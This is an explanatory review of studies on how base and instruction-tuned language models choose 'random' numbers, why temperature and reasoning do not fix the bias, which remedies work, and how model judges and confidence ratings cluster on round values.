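Ansari tested 18 model lines, including Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo, on five ranges that started at 1 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. A base model may not answer a request, so its prompt included two solved examples that ended in a number. To make the comparison fair, Ansari started the tuned models' replies with "Answer: " so that a number would come next there too. In 15 lines, both the base and tuned versions gave usable answers.

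All 15 became less uniform after tuning. The table shows eight of them for the range 1 to 30, where a fair generator would give 17 a probability of 3.3 per cent.

| Model | Distance from uniform, base → tuned | Most likely number, base → tuned | Probability of 17 (%), base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 → 0.966 | 5 → 17 | 3.1 → 99.96 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.178 → 0.964 | 30 → 15 | 2.6 → 0.03 |
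| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 → 0.946 | 15 → 17 | 6.9 → 98.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 → 0.960 | 17 → 15 | 17.8 → 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.110 → 0.784 | 22 → 17 | 4.3 → 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 → 0.623 | 25 → 14 | 4.1 → 7.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 → 0.520 | 19 → 17 | 3.8 → 19.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 → 0.260 | 17 → 17 | 5.7 → 7.0 |

The size of the change varies widely between models. Gemma 3 4B goes from spreading its answers fairly evenly to giving one number almost every time, while SmolLM2 barely changes. OLMo 2 7B, the most uniform of the base models, gives its most common number only 4.5 per cent of the time.

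Tuning also tends to change the most likely number, which stayed the same in only three of the 15 lines. The probability of 17 rose in ten lines and fell in five. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 30 per cent of the time, so these data give no sign that tuning generally favours 17. Tuning consistently narrows the choice, but not towards any particular number.

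The result of fifteen out of fifteen is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the pairs are Qwen models. These share a developer and much of their training, so they are not eight independent tests.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had already found the same contrast by sampling. They collected 1,500 answers between 0 and 10 from the base version of Llama 3.1 and from each of four tuned versions, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tuned versions' answers were much further from uniform, and they gave 7 too often. In this short range, tuning did not change the favourite, since 7 was already the base models' most common answer.

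Ansari suggests two remedies for anyone who needs a fair choice. One is to draw the number with an ordinary random number generator and give it to the model, and this works. The other is to rescale the model's probabilities over the valid numbers and sample from those. As described, this would not help, because it produces the same distribution in which Gemma 3 4B gives 17 a probability of 99.96 per cent.

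### Favourites, endpoints and round numbers

The next table gives the most common favourite in each range. It covers 33 tuned conditions from 17 models. Ansari measured each model twice, with and without the opening "Answer: ", but excluded Mistral 7B's result with the opening because its valid mass was too low. The base column has 16 models.

| Range | Favourite in most tuned conditions | Tuned conditions (of 33) | Favourite in most base models | Base models (of 16) |
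|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 13 |
| 1 to 10 | 7 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| 1 to 20 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 to 30 | 17 | 14 | 17 | 6 |
| 1 to 100 | 42 | 13 | 50 | 4 |

Models largely agree on a favourite number in the two short ranges, but much less in the longer ones. The reputation of 17 as a favourite comes from the range 1 to 30. In the range 1 to 20, where people often call 17 the typical "random" number, it was the most common answer in only two tuned conditions.

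Between 1 and 100, the number 42 led in far more conditions than any other. Next came 73, which led in six, then 47 in two and 37 in one. Those three were the favourites in Coronado-Blázquez's study. Ansari knew of no earlier sampling study in which 42 led at this range, although Jang and colleagues had reported it as GPT-4o's overwhelming favourite.

Models that favour different numbers may still avoid the same ones. In base models, the median probability of the lowest number in a range was between 0.32 and 0.60 of the average for the numbers between the two ends, and the figures for the highest number were similar. In tuned models, the medians for both ends were below a thousandth of that average in every range. When asked for a random number, tuned models therefore almost never answer with just the digit that models overproduce in arithmetic.

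Round numbers show a sharper difference between base and tuned models. Ansari excluded the endpoints and divided the probability on multiples of 10 by their share under a uniform distribution. In base models, the median ratio was 0.99 between 1 and 20, 1.12 between 1 and 30, and 0.92 between 1 and 100, so these models treated round numbers much like any others. In tuned models, the ratios were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.00. Other multiples of 5 also lost probability, but less, with ratios of 0.59 between 1 and 30 and 0.16 between 1 and 100.

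The figures for 1 to 100 deserve the most weight because that range includes nine multiples of 10, not counting the upper limit. On the same count, 1 to 20 includes only 10, and 1 to 30 includes only 10 and 20. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) also cites earlier studies in which models avoided round numbers when asked for random ones.

Tuned models seem to avoid certain numbers partly because they put most of their probability on one favourite. If a model gives 17 a probability of 0.98, every other number falls far below the average, whether it is round or not. Ansari calls the endpoint result the strongest in the study because it does not depend on how anyone groups the numbers, but it has the same problem, since the average for the interior numbers includes the favourite. Comparing the endpoints with the median interior number would show the size of the effect more fairly. The ratio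 for multiples of 10 would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the ratios for random groups of nine other numbers.

Concentration alone would not explain why the favourites are so rarely endpoints. Between 1 and 5, two of the five possible answers are endpoints, yet the favourite was 3 or 4 in 32 of the 33 tuned conditions. Base models also choose the endpoints less often than average, and their answers are spread widely enough for that comparison to be fair.

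### Odd numbers and primes

Much of the apparent preference for odd numbers disappears on closer inspection, although the favourites 3, 7, 17, 37, 47 and 73 are all odd and a simple count supports such a preference.

Between 1 and 5, excluding the endpoints, tuned models chose odd numbers at a median of 4.4 times their uniform share. But the only odd number left in that range is 3, the favourite, so the figure reflects a preference for 3 rather than for odd numbers in general. In longer ranges, avoiding round numbers can also look like a preference for odd ones. If a model never chose a multiple of 10 between 1 and 100 but was equally likely to choose any other number, 50 of its 90 possible answers would be odd.

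Ansari controlled for these effects by removing the endpoints, all multiples of 5 and each model's favourite number, then comparing the average probability of the remaining odd numbers with that of the even ones. A ratio of 1 means no preference for either. Some models put most of their probability on two or three numbers, so Ansari repeated the comparison without each model's top two and then without its top three.

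| Removed besides endpoints and multiples of 5 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 1.64 | 1.24 | 2.09 |
| The top two numbers | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| The top three numbers | 1.21 | 1.54 | 1.20 |

These medians for tuned conditions stay above 1, but individual conditions differ a great deal. With only the favourite removed, 21 conditions preferred odd numbers and 12 preferred even ones in both the 1 to 20 and 1 to 30 ranges, a split that chance could easily produce. Between 1 and 100, 27 of the 33 conditions preferred odd numbers, which would be very unlikely by chance if the conditions were independent. All 16 base models also leaned towards odd numbers in this range, with a median ratio of 1.16, so the preference does not begin with tuning.

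Many of the favourites are also prime, although 4, a popular answer between 1 and 5, is not. Coronado-Blázquez connects this with a human feeling that primes look more random. Ansari tested the idea by comparing primes with other odd numbers, again excluding multiples of 5, endpoints and favourites. Tuned models gave the average prime 2.10 times as much probability as the average non-prime between 1 and 30, and 1.52 times between 1 and 100.

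A model that favours primes and one that only avoids multiples of 3 would give nearly the same result, because the non-primes used for comparison are mostly multiples of 3. Between 1 and 30, the only odd non-primes that are not multiples of 5 are 9, 21 and 27, all multiples of 3. Between 1 and 100 there are sixteen such numbers, and all but 49, 77 and 91 are multiples of 3. Ansari leaves open which explanation is right and suggests a range up to 1,000, which contains many more non-primes that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

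### How the choices compare with people's

People also favour 7. Kubovy and Psotka (1976), in *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices*, asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. According to Ansari's summary, 28.4 per cent of the 1,770 people in this study and three earlier ones chose 7, nearly three times an equal share. *A short note on number preference* describes the preference as usual in Europe and the USA, and tries to reconcile a cultural explanation with a cognitive one.

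Kubovy and Psotka's other experiments count against the idea that people simply find 7 attractive. According to The Ruffian, only about 17 per cent of people chose 7 from the range 6 to 15, and about the same share chose it from 0 to 9 when the researcher had casually mentioned 7 as an example. Both figures are above an equal share of 10 per cent, but if people had a fixed liking for 7, the share choosing it should not have dropped so much. When the range was the twenties, 27.7 per cent chose 27, but when it was the seventies, only 15.5 per cent chose 77. Kubovy and Psotka thought that 77 looked too obvious.

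Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous. Numbers at the ends of the range do not seem spontaneous, and perhaps 5 does not either, because it is the traditional midpoint. The digits 2, 4, 6 and 8 form a familiar group, as do 3, 6 and 9, which leaves 7.

Tuned models partly fit the conjecture. They avoid endpoints, and most of them prefer odd numbers between 1 and 100. They do not avoid midpoints in general, since 3 is both the midpoint and the favourite between 1 and 5. In the longer ranges the midpoint is a multiple of 5, so Ansari looked at a neighbour instead, such as 16 in place of 15. The neighbour ranked below the middle of its comparison group only between 1 and 100, and then only slightly. The top choices in two ranges also go against the conjecture, because 14 is even and 42 is even and a multiple of 3.

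Kubovy and Psotka's account does not cover the avoidance of round numbers, and Ansari found no equivalent in the human studies used for comparison. But there is at least informal evidence that people avoid them too. Coronado-Blázquez cites a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. Popular choices included 37 and 73, which several models also favour.

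In *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, Nelson (2013) asked one group of people for a random number between 1 and 100 and another for their favourite number. Among the random choices, 5, 67 and 69 tied for most common. The number 42 stood out only among the favourites, and Nelson mentions Douglas Adams as one source of its fame. About 570 people took part, too few to rank a hundred numbers reliably. Still, GPT-4o's usual answer when asked for a random number looks more like what people say when asked for a favourite.

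Even when a model and people prefer the same number, the strength of that preference differs greatly. People pick 7 roughly three times out of ten, while GPT-4o picked it in more than nine calls out of ten.

Studies of number sequences are poor evidence of how people choose a single number. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014), in *Not all numbers are equal*, analysed sequences of about 100 numbers between 1 and 10 from 134 adults. The adults slightly preferred the lower half of the range, with 51.3 responses from 1 to 5 and 48.7 from 6 to 10, and especially favoured 1, 2 and 3. Coronado-Blázquez cites this work as evidence that people tend to choose 3 or 4 between 1 and 5, but a person who has already said 7 several times faces a different task from someone asked for one number.

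When West and Potts asked models for a sequence of ten numbers between 0 and 10, the overall frequencies were closer to uniform than when they asked for a single number. But the tuned models' sequences most often contained no repeated numbers, while both the base models' sequences and truly random ones most often contain three repeats.

### How far the measurements reach

Ansari's study is a single-author preprint that covers models of up to 8 billion parameters and uses English prompts, nearly always with the same wording. The wording may matter a good deal. Tuned Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.98 in Ansari's test, but only 0.60 on the prompt from Huang and Liu described earlier, which asked for an integer without mentioning randomness. The two tests differed in other ways too, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. Coronado-Blázquez found that prompting in another language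 can change the favourite number.

Larger models do not seem to avoid this bias. In West and Potts's test of single numbers, every 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, base or tuned, was further from uniform than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

The evidence on commercial models consists almost entirely of sampled answers. Ansari explains that closed models do not expose their probability distributions, but some expose part of them. In other tests, Jang and colleagues used OpenAI's API to read the probabilities of GPT-4o's twenty most likely tokens. Twenty tokens are too few to cover the numbers from 1 to 100, but they might be enough to apply Ansari's method to a commercial model for the numbers from 1 to 10.

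## Why temperature and reasoning do not make the choice uniform

A language model can describe a uniform distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, includes an example. When asked to sample a digit from 0 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons that each digit should have a probability of one in ten. It then picks 7, calls the choice "random enough for this operation", and answers 7.

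A model can describe the distribution just by writing a correct sentence. To sample from it, the model also has to assign the right probabilities to its tokens when it chooses, because the decoder's random draw is the only source of randomness.

### What a fair choice requires

To choose uniformly from the digits 0 to 9, a model would give ten tokens equal logits. Longer ranges are harder. If a model writes digit by digit and chooses uniformly from 1 to 30, its first token should be 1 or 2 with probability 11/30 each, 3 with probability 2/30, and each digit from 4 to 9 with probability 1/30. After a 1, stopping and each of the ten possible next digits should have probability 1/11. After a 3, the model should stop half the time and write 0 the other half. The prompt contains none of these fractions, so the model has to compute them.

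The same problem affects choices between actions. Gu and colleagues point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the probability of that token does not determine which way the model moves.

### Tests on separate calls

Gu and colleagues asked models for a digit from 0 to 9, a number between 0 and 1, or a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They made 1,024 separate calls per test, so the model could not see its earlier answers, and compared the answers with the target distribution. Each test gave a p-value, the probability that a sampler following the target would produce answers at least this far from it. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro failed all three tests, and the largest of the twelve p-values was about 2 × 10⁻⁴².

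The March 2026 version of the study by Gu and colleagues reports that Qwen3-8B produced its two most frequent digits 432 and 405 times, while a uniform sampler would produce each about 102 times. The model's total variation distance from uniform was therefore about 0.62.

Some of the bias depends on an option's place in the list. Given the options left, right, up, down and fire, the model answered "up" in 630 of 1,024 calls. With "up" and "down" moved to the front, it answered "left" or "right" in 994. "Left" and "right" were third and fourth in the new list, and "up" had been third in the old one.

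In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions with 1,000 separate calls each. Ten passed no test. Llama 4 Scout passed one, which asked for a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise. Five of the other models missed that target by 0.32, about the error a model would make by answering 1 every time.

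### The probabilities before any reasoning

Gu and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their base versions. They turned reasoning off, asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and read the logits of the first token. The distances in the last column are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Model | Two highest probabilities (%) | Lowest probability (%) | Distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
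| Qwen3-8B | 66.2 and 31.3 | below 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 13.5 and 13.5 | 5.0 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 69.4 and 15.5 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| OLMo 3 7B Base | 13.6 and 13.2 | 5.7 | 0.11 |

The base models are far closer to uniform, as in Ansari's measurements. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current language models lack a functional internal sampler, but a pass-or-fail test on 1,000 answers cannot detect how much closer the base models are. Qwen3-8B-Base's distribution is about six times closer to uniform than the reasoning version's, yet 1,000 digits drawn from it would almost certainly fail too.

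### What temperature can change

Dividing every logit by a temperature T raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. OLMo 3 7B Think gives 3 a probability of 69.4 per cent and 7 a probability of 15.5 per cent, a ratio of about 4.5. At a temperature of 2, the ratio falls to the square root of 4.5, or about 2.1. The table applies this calculation to the model's probabilities for all ten digits and ignores other tokens.

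| Temperature | Probability of 3 (%) | Probability of 7 (%) | Probability of 1 (%) | Distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4 | 15.5 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 19.1 | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 20.3 | 15.1 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 6.5 | 0.10 |

Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together but never changes their order. At a temperature of about 10, the model is only as close to uniform as its base version is at a temperature of 1.

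Long before that, other tokens take up most of the probability. Suppose the vocabulary contains 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit 20 nats below that of 3. Together they have about 0.01 per cent of the probability at a temperature of 1, but about 65 per cent at a temperature of 2, so most answers are no longer digits. Truncation can exclude these tokens, but it does not make the remaining digits more equally likely, and it may remove the rarer ones. Ansari's measurements, described earlier, show that truncation makes the distribution slightly less uniform.

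Temperature can change how complete numbers rank by probability when they take more than one token. Suppose a model's first token is "1" with probability 0.6 and "4" with probability 0.4. After "1" it writes 7 or 5 with equal probability, and after "4" it writes 2 with probability 0.8 and 7 with probability 0.2. At a temperature of 1, 42 is the most likely number, with a probability of 0.32 compared with 0.30 for 17. At a temperature of 0.5, the model is more likely to start with "1", so 17 becomes more likely than 42, with a probability of 0.35 compared with 0.29.

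Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2, eight top-p settings and six top-k settings, changing one setting at a time. Every p-value for the uniform distributions stayed near zero. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen3-8B gave its most frequent digit 591 times in 1,024 calls. At 2.0, it gave two digits about 350 times each, and its distance from uniform was still about 0.51. The models also failed the test at temperatures from 2.5 to 10, where they often did not answer in the requested format.

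Zhao and colleagues ran similar checks on GPT-4o and Gemma 3 with temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and top-p from 0.9 to 1. The models passed one of 180 tests on separate calls.

### Choosing during the reasoning

A reasoning model may pick its number many tokens before it writes the answer. Once the reasoning contains "I'll pick 7", the model only has to copy the 7, so its logits at that point no longer show how it chose. For this reason, Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off when they measured logits. Choosing during the reasoning also limits what temperature can do, because a higher temperature adds randomness to every word of the reasoning, not just the one where the model picks the number.

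Reasoning can also move the bias to an earlier choice. When Qwen3-14B had to choose a random letter, it used the middle-square method, a real algorithm. It squared a starting number, or *seed*, of 1234 to get 1522756, extracted 2275, and divided by 26, leaving a remainder of 13, which corresponds to the letter m. The arithmetic is correct, but 1234 is an obvious choice of seed, and the same steps will produce an m every time the model starts with it.

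A model's final answer does not always match its reasoning. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning settled on 3, but the model answered 8. But the published reasoning is a summary, so the full version may explain the change.

Reasoning does not cause the bias. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a number from 1 to 100 with reasoning turned off, it answered 42 every time. With reasoning on, its answers varied more but were still far from uniform. Gemini 2.5 Flash was biased in both modes.

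### When someone can exploit the pattern

A biased choice does little harm when a user only wants an arbitrary number, but it can matter in a multiple-choice test, where a student who noticed the bias could gain marks by guessing. Zhao and colleagues asked models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, one per call, with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put the correct answer at B in 46.8 per cent of questions and at D in 5.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, put it at C in 54.6 per cent.

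Gu and colleagues tested a case with an attacker. A model acts as a security agent that can inspect one of four servers on each request, and an attack succeeds if it hits a server that the agent is not inspecting. The best policy is to choose each server with probability 1/4, so that any attack succeeds 75 per cent of the time. If the agent favours some servers, the attacker can aim at the one it inspects least, with a success rate of

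1 − (probability of inspecting the least-inspected server)

The prompt told the model to select each server for inspection with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker could not exploit its choices. Over 1,024 calls each, three Gemini models chose so unevenly that the attacker's best success rate rose to between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent. The model with the 99.9 per cent rate inspected its least-inspected server about once in a thousand requests.

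These rates are for an attacker who knows which server the agent neglects. An attacker would learn this by watching the agent for long enough, and might also learn it by running the same model with the same prompt.

### Remedies and their costs

The remedies below leave the model's parameters unchanged. They differ mainly in whether the randomness comes from the model's own token probabilities or from a source outside the model.

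| Remedy | Source of the randomness | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model its earlier answers | Token probabilities | Calls run one after another, and repeats are too rare |
| Ask for many numbers at once | Token probabilities | The list may have the wrong length or repeat in cycles |
| Rescale logits over valid answers | Token probabilities | Requires access to logits, and the skew remains |
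| Supply a random number to convert | Outside program | The model has to reason through every draw |
| Simulate a generator in text | Seed from outside | Every draw requires long multiplication |
| Ask for answers with probabilities | Depends on who makes the draw | The list may omit valid answers |
| Call a random number generator | Outside program | Requires a tool and a properly set seed |

When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier digits, the overall frequencies became close to uniform. But the model gave the same digit twice in a row only 14 times in 1,023 steps, when a fair sampler would do so about 102 times. When shown only the last digit, it never repeated that digit, and it followed a 7 with 1 or 2 in 302 of 363 cases. Qwen3-32B did poorly even with the full history, and Gemini did not produce a correct Gaussian distribution with either version of the method.

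Inspecting each server equally often would not protect the servers if the agent avoided repeats in the same way, because the attacker could hit the server that the agent had just inspected. If repeats fell below the fair rate by the same factor as in the digit test, this attack would succeed about 97 per cent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also asked for 1,000 samples in a single reply. GPT-4o passed six of the 15 tests, and the median model passed one. GPT-4o's result depended heavily on the top-p setting. It passed only two tests at 0.95 and none at 0.9.

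Passing such a test is weak evidence of randomness because the test doesn't measure order. Writing the digits from 0 to 9 in sequence a hundred times would give a perfect score. In some of Gu and colleagues' runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly repeated a cycle of ten digits. It also wrote more than 10,000 numbers in some replies to a request for 1,024. The first number in its lists was still biased.

Rescaling the logits over the valid answers leaves a tuned model's skew in place, as the previous section explained. Rescaling makes more sense with a base model, such as the two in the table of first-token probabilities, if a distance of about 0.1 from uniform is acceptable.

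Models do much better when the prompt contains a random number between 0 and 1 and they only have to convert it into a choice. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.6394 and a list of seven colours. The model multiplied the number by 7 to get about 4.48, rounded down to 4, and chose purple, the colour at position 4 counting from 0.

Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more passed the test for digits from 0 to 9. The four sizes that passed all had a p-value of 0.23, which would be expected if they had converted the same inputs correctly. Only the models with 8 billion parameters or more passed with a Gaussian target, which needs harder arithmetic. The method needs an outside source of randomness, and for a simple choice the program that supplies it could make the draw itself. The method is more useful when the model first has to work out the probabilities from the situation.

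**A simulated generator.** Gu and colleagues also put the code of a small random number generator in the prompt, along with a seed, and asked the model to work through it without running any code. For a digit from 0 to 9 the steps are

state = (1103515245 × seed + 12345) mod 2³¹

digit = state mod 10

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Qwen3-1.7B got the right digit only 21.3 per cent of the time, but Qwen3-8B managed 97.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3 per cent. The models struggled with a Gaussian generator, which needs a second round of multiplication with a much larger number. When Gu and colleagues had the models choose the seed as well, the seeds were biased.

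Even a perfectly simulated generator can produce predictable digits. Gu and colleagues suggest using the call number plus a constant as the seed. With this generator, the seeds 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the digits 0, 7, 2 and 9. Consecutive seeds always alternate between even and odd digits, because both constants in the formula are odd and taking the two remainders does not change whether a number is even or odd. Counting how often each digit appears would not reveal this pattern.

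Gu and colleagues also mention verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to make models' answers more varied. The prompt asks for a set of candidate answers with a probability for each, which uses the model's ability to describe a distribution. An answer must still be drawn from the list. The result follows the stated probabilities if a program makes the draw, but it is biased again if the model picks the answer it tends to favour. The method adds nothing for numbers from 1 to 30, since the valid answers are already known. It suits open-ended requests, where no program could list the options in advance.

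Calling an external random number generator is the most direct remedy, but it can also fail. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, and the answers were still heavily biased. The code called an ordinary random function, but the environment that ran it probably set the same seed each time. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but the Gemini 2.5 models did not always follow the instruction. Calls made at almost the same moment could also get the same seed.

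Gu and colleagues therefore suggest giving the model access to a random number generator that keeps its state between calls. The generator would need a seed only once, and each later request would continue the same sequence.

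## Round and repeated values in ratings, confidence statements and invented data

Tuned models almost never choose a multiple of 10 when asked for a random number between 1 and 100, but they usually choose round numbers when asked to grade a text out of 100 or to state how sure they are of an answer. These grades and confidence statements should not be compared with a uniform distribution, because a grade should depend on the text, and a stated confidence on how likely the answer is to be right. People also round grades and percentages, so some of the clustering may be convention rather than error.

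### Scores from model judges

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, since human graders cost more. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score summaries of news articles on a scale from 1 to 100. The 64,000 scores peaked at round numbers such as 70, 80 and 90. The models gave 90 and 95 far more often than 92, and rarely gave scores below 60, a range that academic graders often ignore too.

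The experts who rated the same summaries used a scale from 1 to 5, so the study cannot show whether people would have rounded as much on a finer one. A finer scale did not always bring GPT-4's ranking of the summaries closer to the experts'. Stureborg and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.339 with scores from 1 to 5, 0.428 with 1 to 10, and 0.383 with 1 to 100.

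In *CBEval* (2024), models that graded student essays favoured multiples of 5 and gave 65 out of 100 most often. Round numbers in the question also affected the answers. A model's probability of preferring a stock should have fallen steadily as the stock's percentage loss rose, but it jumped at multiples of 10.

Scores also cluster on scales too short to contain many round numbers. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) had base and tuned versions of four open models score machine translations from 0 to 9, using 1,000 translations for each of seven language pairs. They compared the results with human scores for the same translations. The distribution of human scores varied by language pair, but the tuned models' scores mostly clustered around 8 regardless of the pair. Rounding would not cause this, because a grader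 who rounds still gives bad translations lower scores.

To measure the concentration, Sato and colleagues used kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and rises when most values sit in a narrow peak with a few far away. For English-to-German translations, kurtosis was 1.5 for the human scores and 128 for the scores from tuned Gemma 7B. Their tables only partly support their conclusion that tuning causes the bias. Tuning raised kurtosis in all 12 comparisons on grading grammar corrections, but in only 15 of the 28 on grading translations. Kurtosis can also miss a preference for certain numbers. If a model gave only 2s and 8s, in equal numbers, the kurtosis of its scores would be −2, the lowest possible value.

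Clustered scores can still be useful. The tuned models' translation scores correlated better with human scores than the base models' scores in 24 of the 28 comparisons. All four exceptions involved Gemma, which had the most concentrated scores in most language pairs.

An 8 out of 9 and a 90 out of 100 mean much the same thing: good, but short of perfect. The models may therefore prefer a position on the scale rather than a digit. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested whether a model's random choices predict its favourite grades. They asked five open models for random numbers within the range of a grading scale, then corrected the models' grades for the preferences they found:

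adjusted logit = logit + λ × [log(fair share) − log(share in random choice)]

If λ = 1 and the model picks a digit twice as often as a fair generator would, the digit's log-odds fall by 0.69 nat, which halves its odds.

The correction did little to improve helpfulness grades on a scale from 0 to 4. Human graders gave 4 most often, but four of the five models gave most answers a 3. Since the models had little preference for 3 when choosing at random, the correction made 3 even more likely.

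Random choices also changed markedly when Asato and colleagues put the grading instructions before the request for a random number. In a sentence-similarity test, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.62 without correction, 0.65 with the correction that left out the instructions, and 0.72 with the one that included them. Nearly all of the gain from 0.65 to 0.72 came from Llama 3.1 8B. The other four models averaged 0.78 with either correction.

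The random choices in this experiment conflict with Ansari's. In Asato and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 favoured the highest number and Gemma 2 favoured both ends of the range. When choosing from 1 to 5, nearly all of Ansari's tuned models favoured 3 and avoided the ends. One possible reason is that Asato and colleagues, unlike Ansari, set no minimum for the valid mass, so their figures may describe answers that a model rarely writes.

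Shifting the scale more directly separates a preference for a digit from a preference for a position on the scale. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the five-point ranges 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. A model that prefers the digit 4 should keep favouring it as the range shifts, while one that prefers the second-best grade should move from 3 to 4, 5 and 6. The paper reports that agreement with human graders changes with the range, so the digits themselves make some difference.

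Studies disagree on which scale works best. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and the weakest on 0 to 10, whereas GPT-4 did better with ten steps than with five in the 2024 study. The newer study measured agreement in the scores themselves, while the older one measured only agreement in their order. The choice of scale can also change the average grade. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded its own answers. Moving from a five-point scale to 0–100 changed the rescaled average by at most 1.3 points on five test sets, but lowered it by 4.1 points on the sixth, Arena-Hard.

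### Percentages stated as confidence

A program can prompt a model for its confidence in an answer and discard the answer if the figure is low. These figures should match the model's accuracy, so about 95 per cent of the answers given with 95 per cent confidence should be right. Repeating one value is not necessarily an error. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time and cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should give 95 per cent every time.

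Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for an answer and a whole-number confidence rating from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The questions came from a general-knowledge test, a set of 1,319 school maths problems and a test of common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, and its three most common values made up at least 78 per cent of its confidence ratings.

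Dai and Wang then repeated the test with unusual scales, including 0–97 and 3–38. About a fifth of the whole numbers on each scale are multiples of 5. In the table, the second and third columns are for the maths problems, and the last three are averages over all three tests.

| Model | Favourite confidence (share of answers, %) | Correct when it gave that figure (%) | Multiples of 5 on 0–100 (%) | On 0–97 (%) | On 3–38 (%) |
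|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (43.1) | 85 | 94.2 | 89.1 | 58.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36.4) | 79 | 88.7 | 85.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (52.0) | 83 | 92.1 | 89.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39.5) | 76 | 90.1 | 87.5 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (69.2) | 79 | 96.5 | 93.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56.8) | 71 | 95.3 | 92.8 | 68.5 |

The round numbers may be a convention, but rounding to the nearest multiple of 5 moves a figure by at most 2.5 points, and most of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is overconfidence. If GPT-5.2 were well calibrated apart from rounding, between 92.5 and 97.5 per cent of the answers it gave 95 per cent confidence would have been right, but only 85 per cent were. Across the six models, the gap between the most common confidence figure and the accuracy averaged 10 to 29 points.

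Results on the 0–97 scale show a strong bias towards round numbers. When the scale ended at 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the maximum, meaning absolute certainty, on about two thirds of the questions. When it ended at 97, 93.8 per cent of the model's answers were still multiples of 5, so it gave the maximum on at most about 6 per cent of questions. On the 3–38 scale, rounding to multiples of 5 loses more precision, because a step of 5 covers 14 per cent of the range. Depending on the model, 8.6 to 21.2 per cent of answers on this scale fell well outside the permitted range.

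Coarse steps may do no harm on an ordinary scale. A scale from 0 to 20 is only as fine as multiples of 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, but every model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better on the shorter scale. However, Jhang (2026) found in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that smaller scales increased the error on questions whose correct answer is an exact probability. For example, if 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases but also flags 10 per cent of healthy people, someone who tests positive has an 8.33 per cent chance of having the disease. With only ten equal steps, the nearest answer would be 10 per cent.

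Small differences in Dai and Wang's figures deserve caution, because their averages do not always match the individual results. For instance, they report an average accuracy of 81 per cent for GPT-5.2, but its scores of 85, 78 and 74 average 79.

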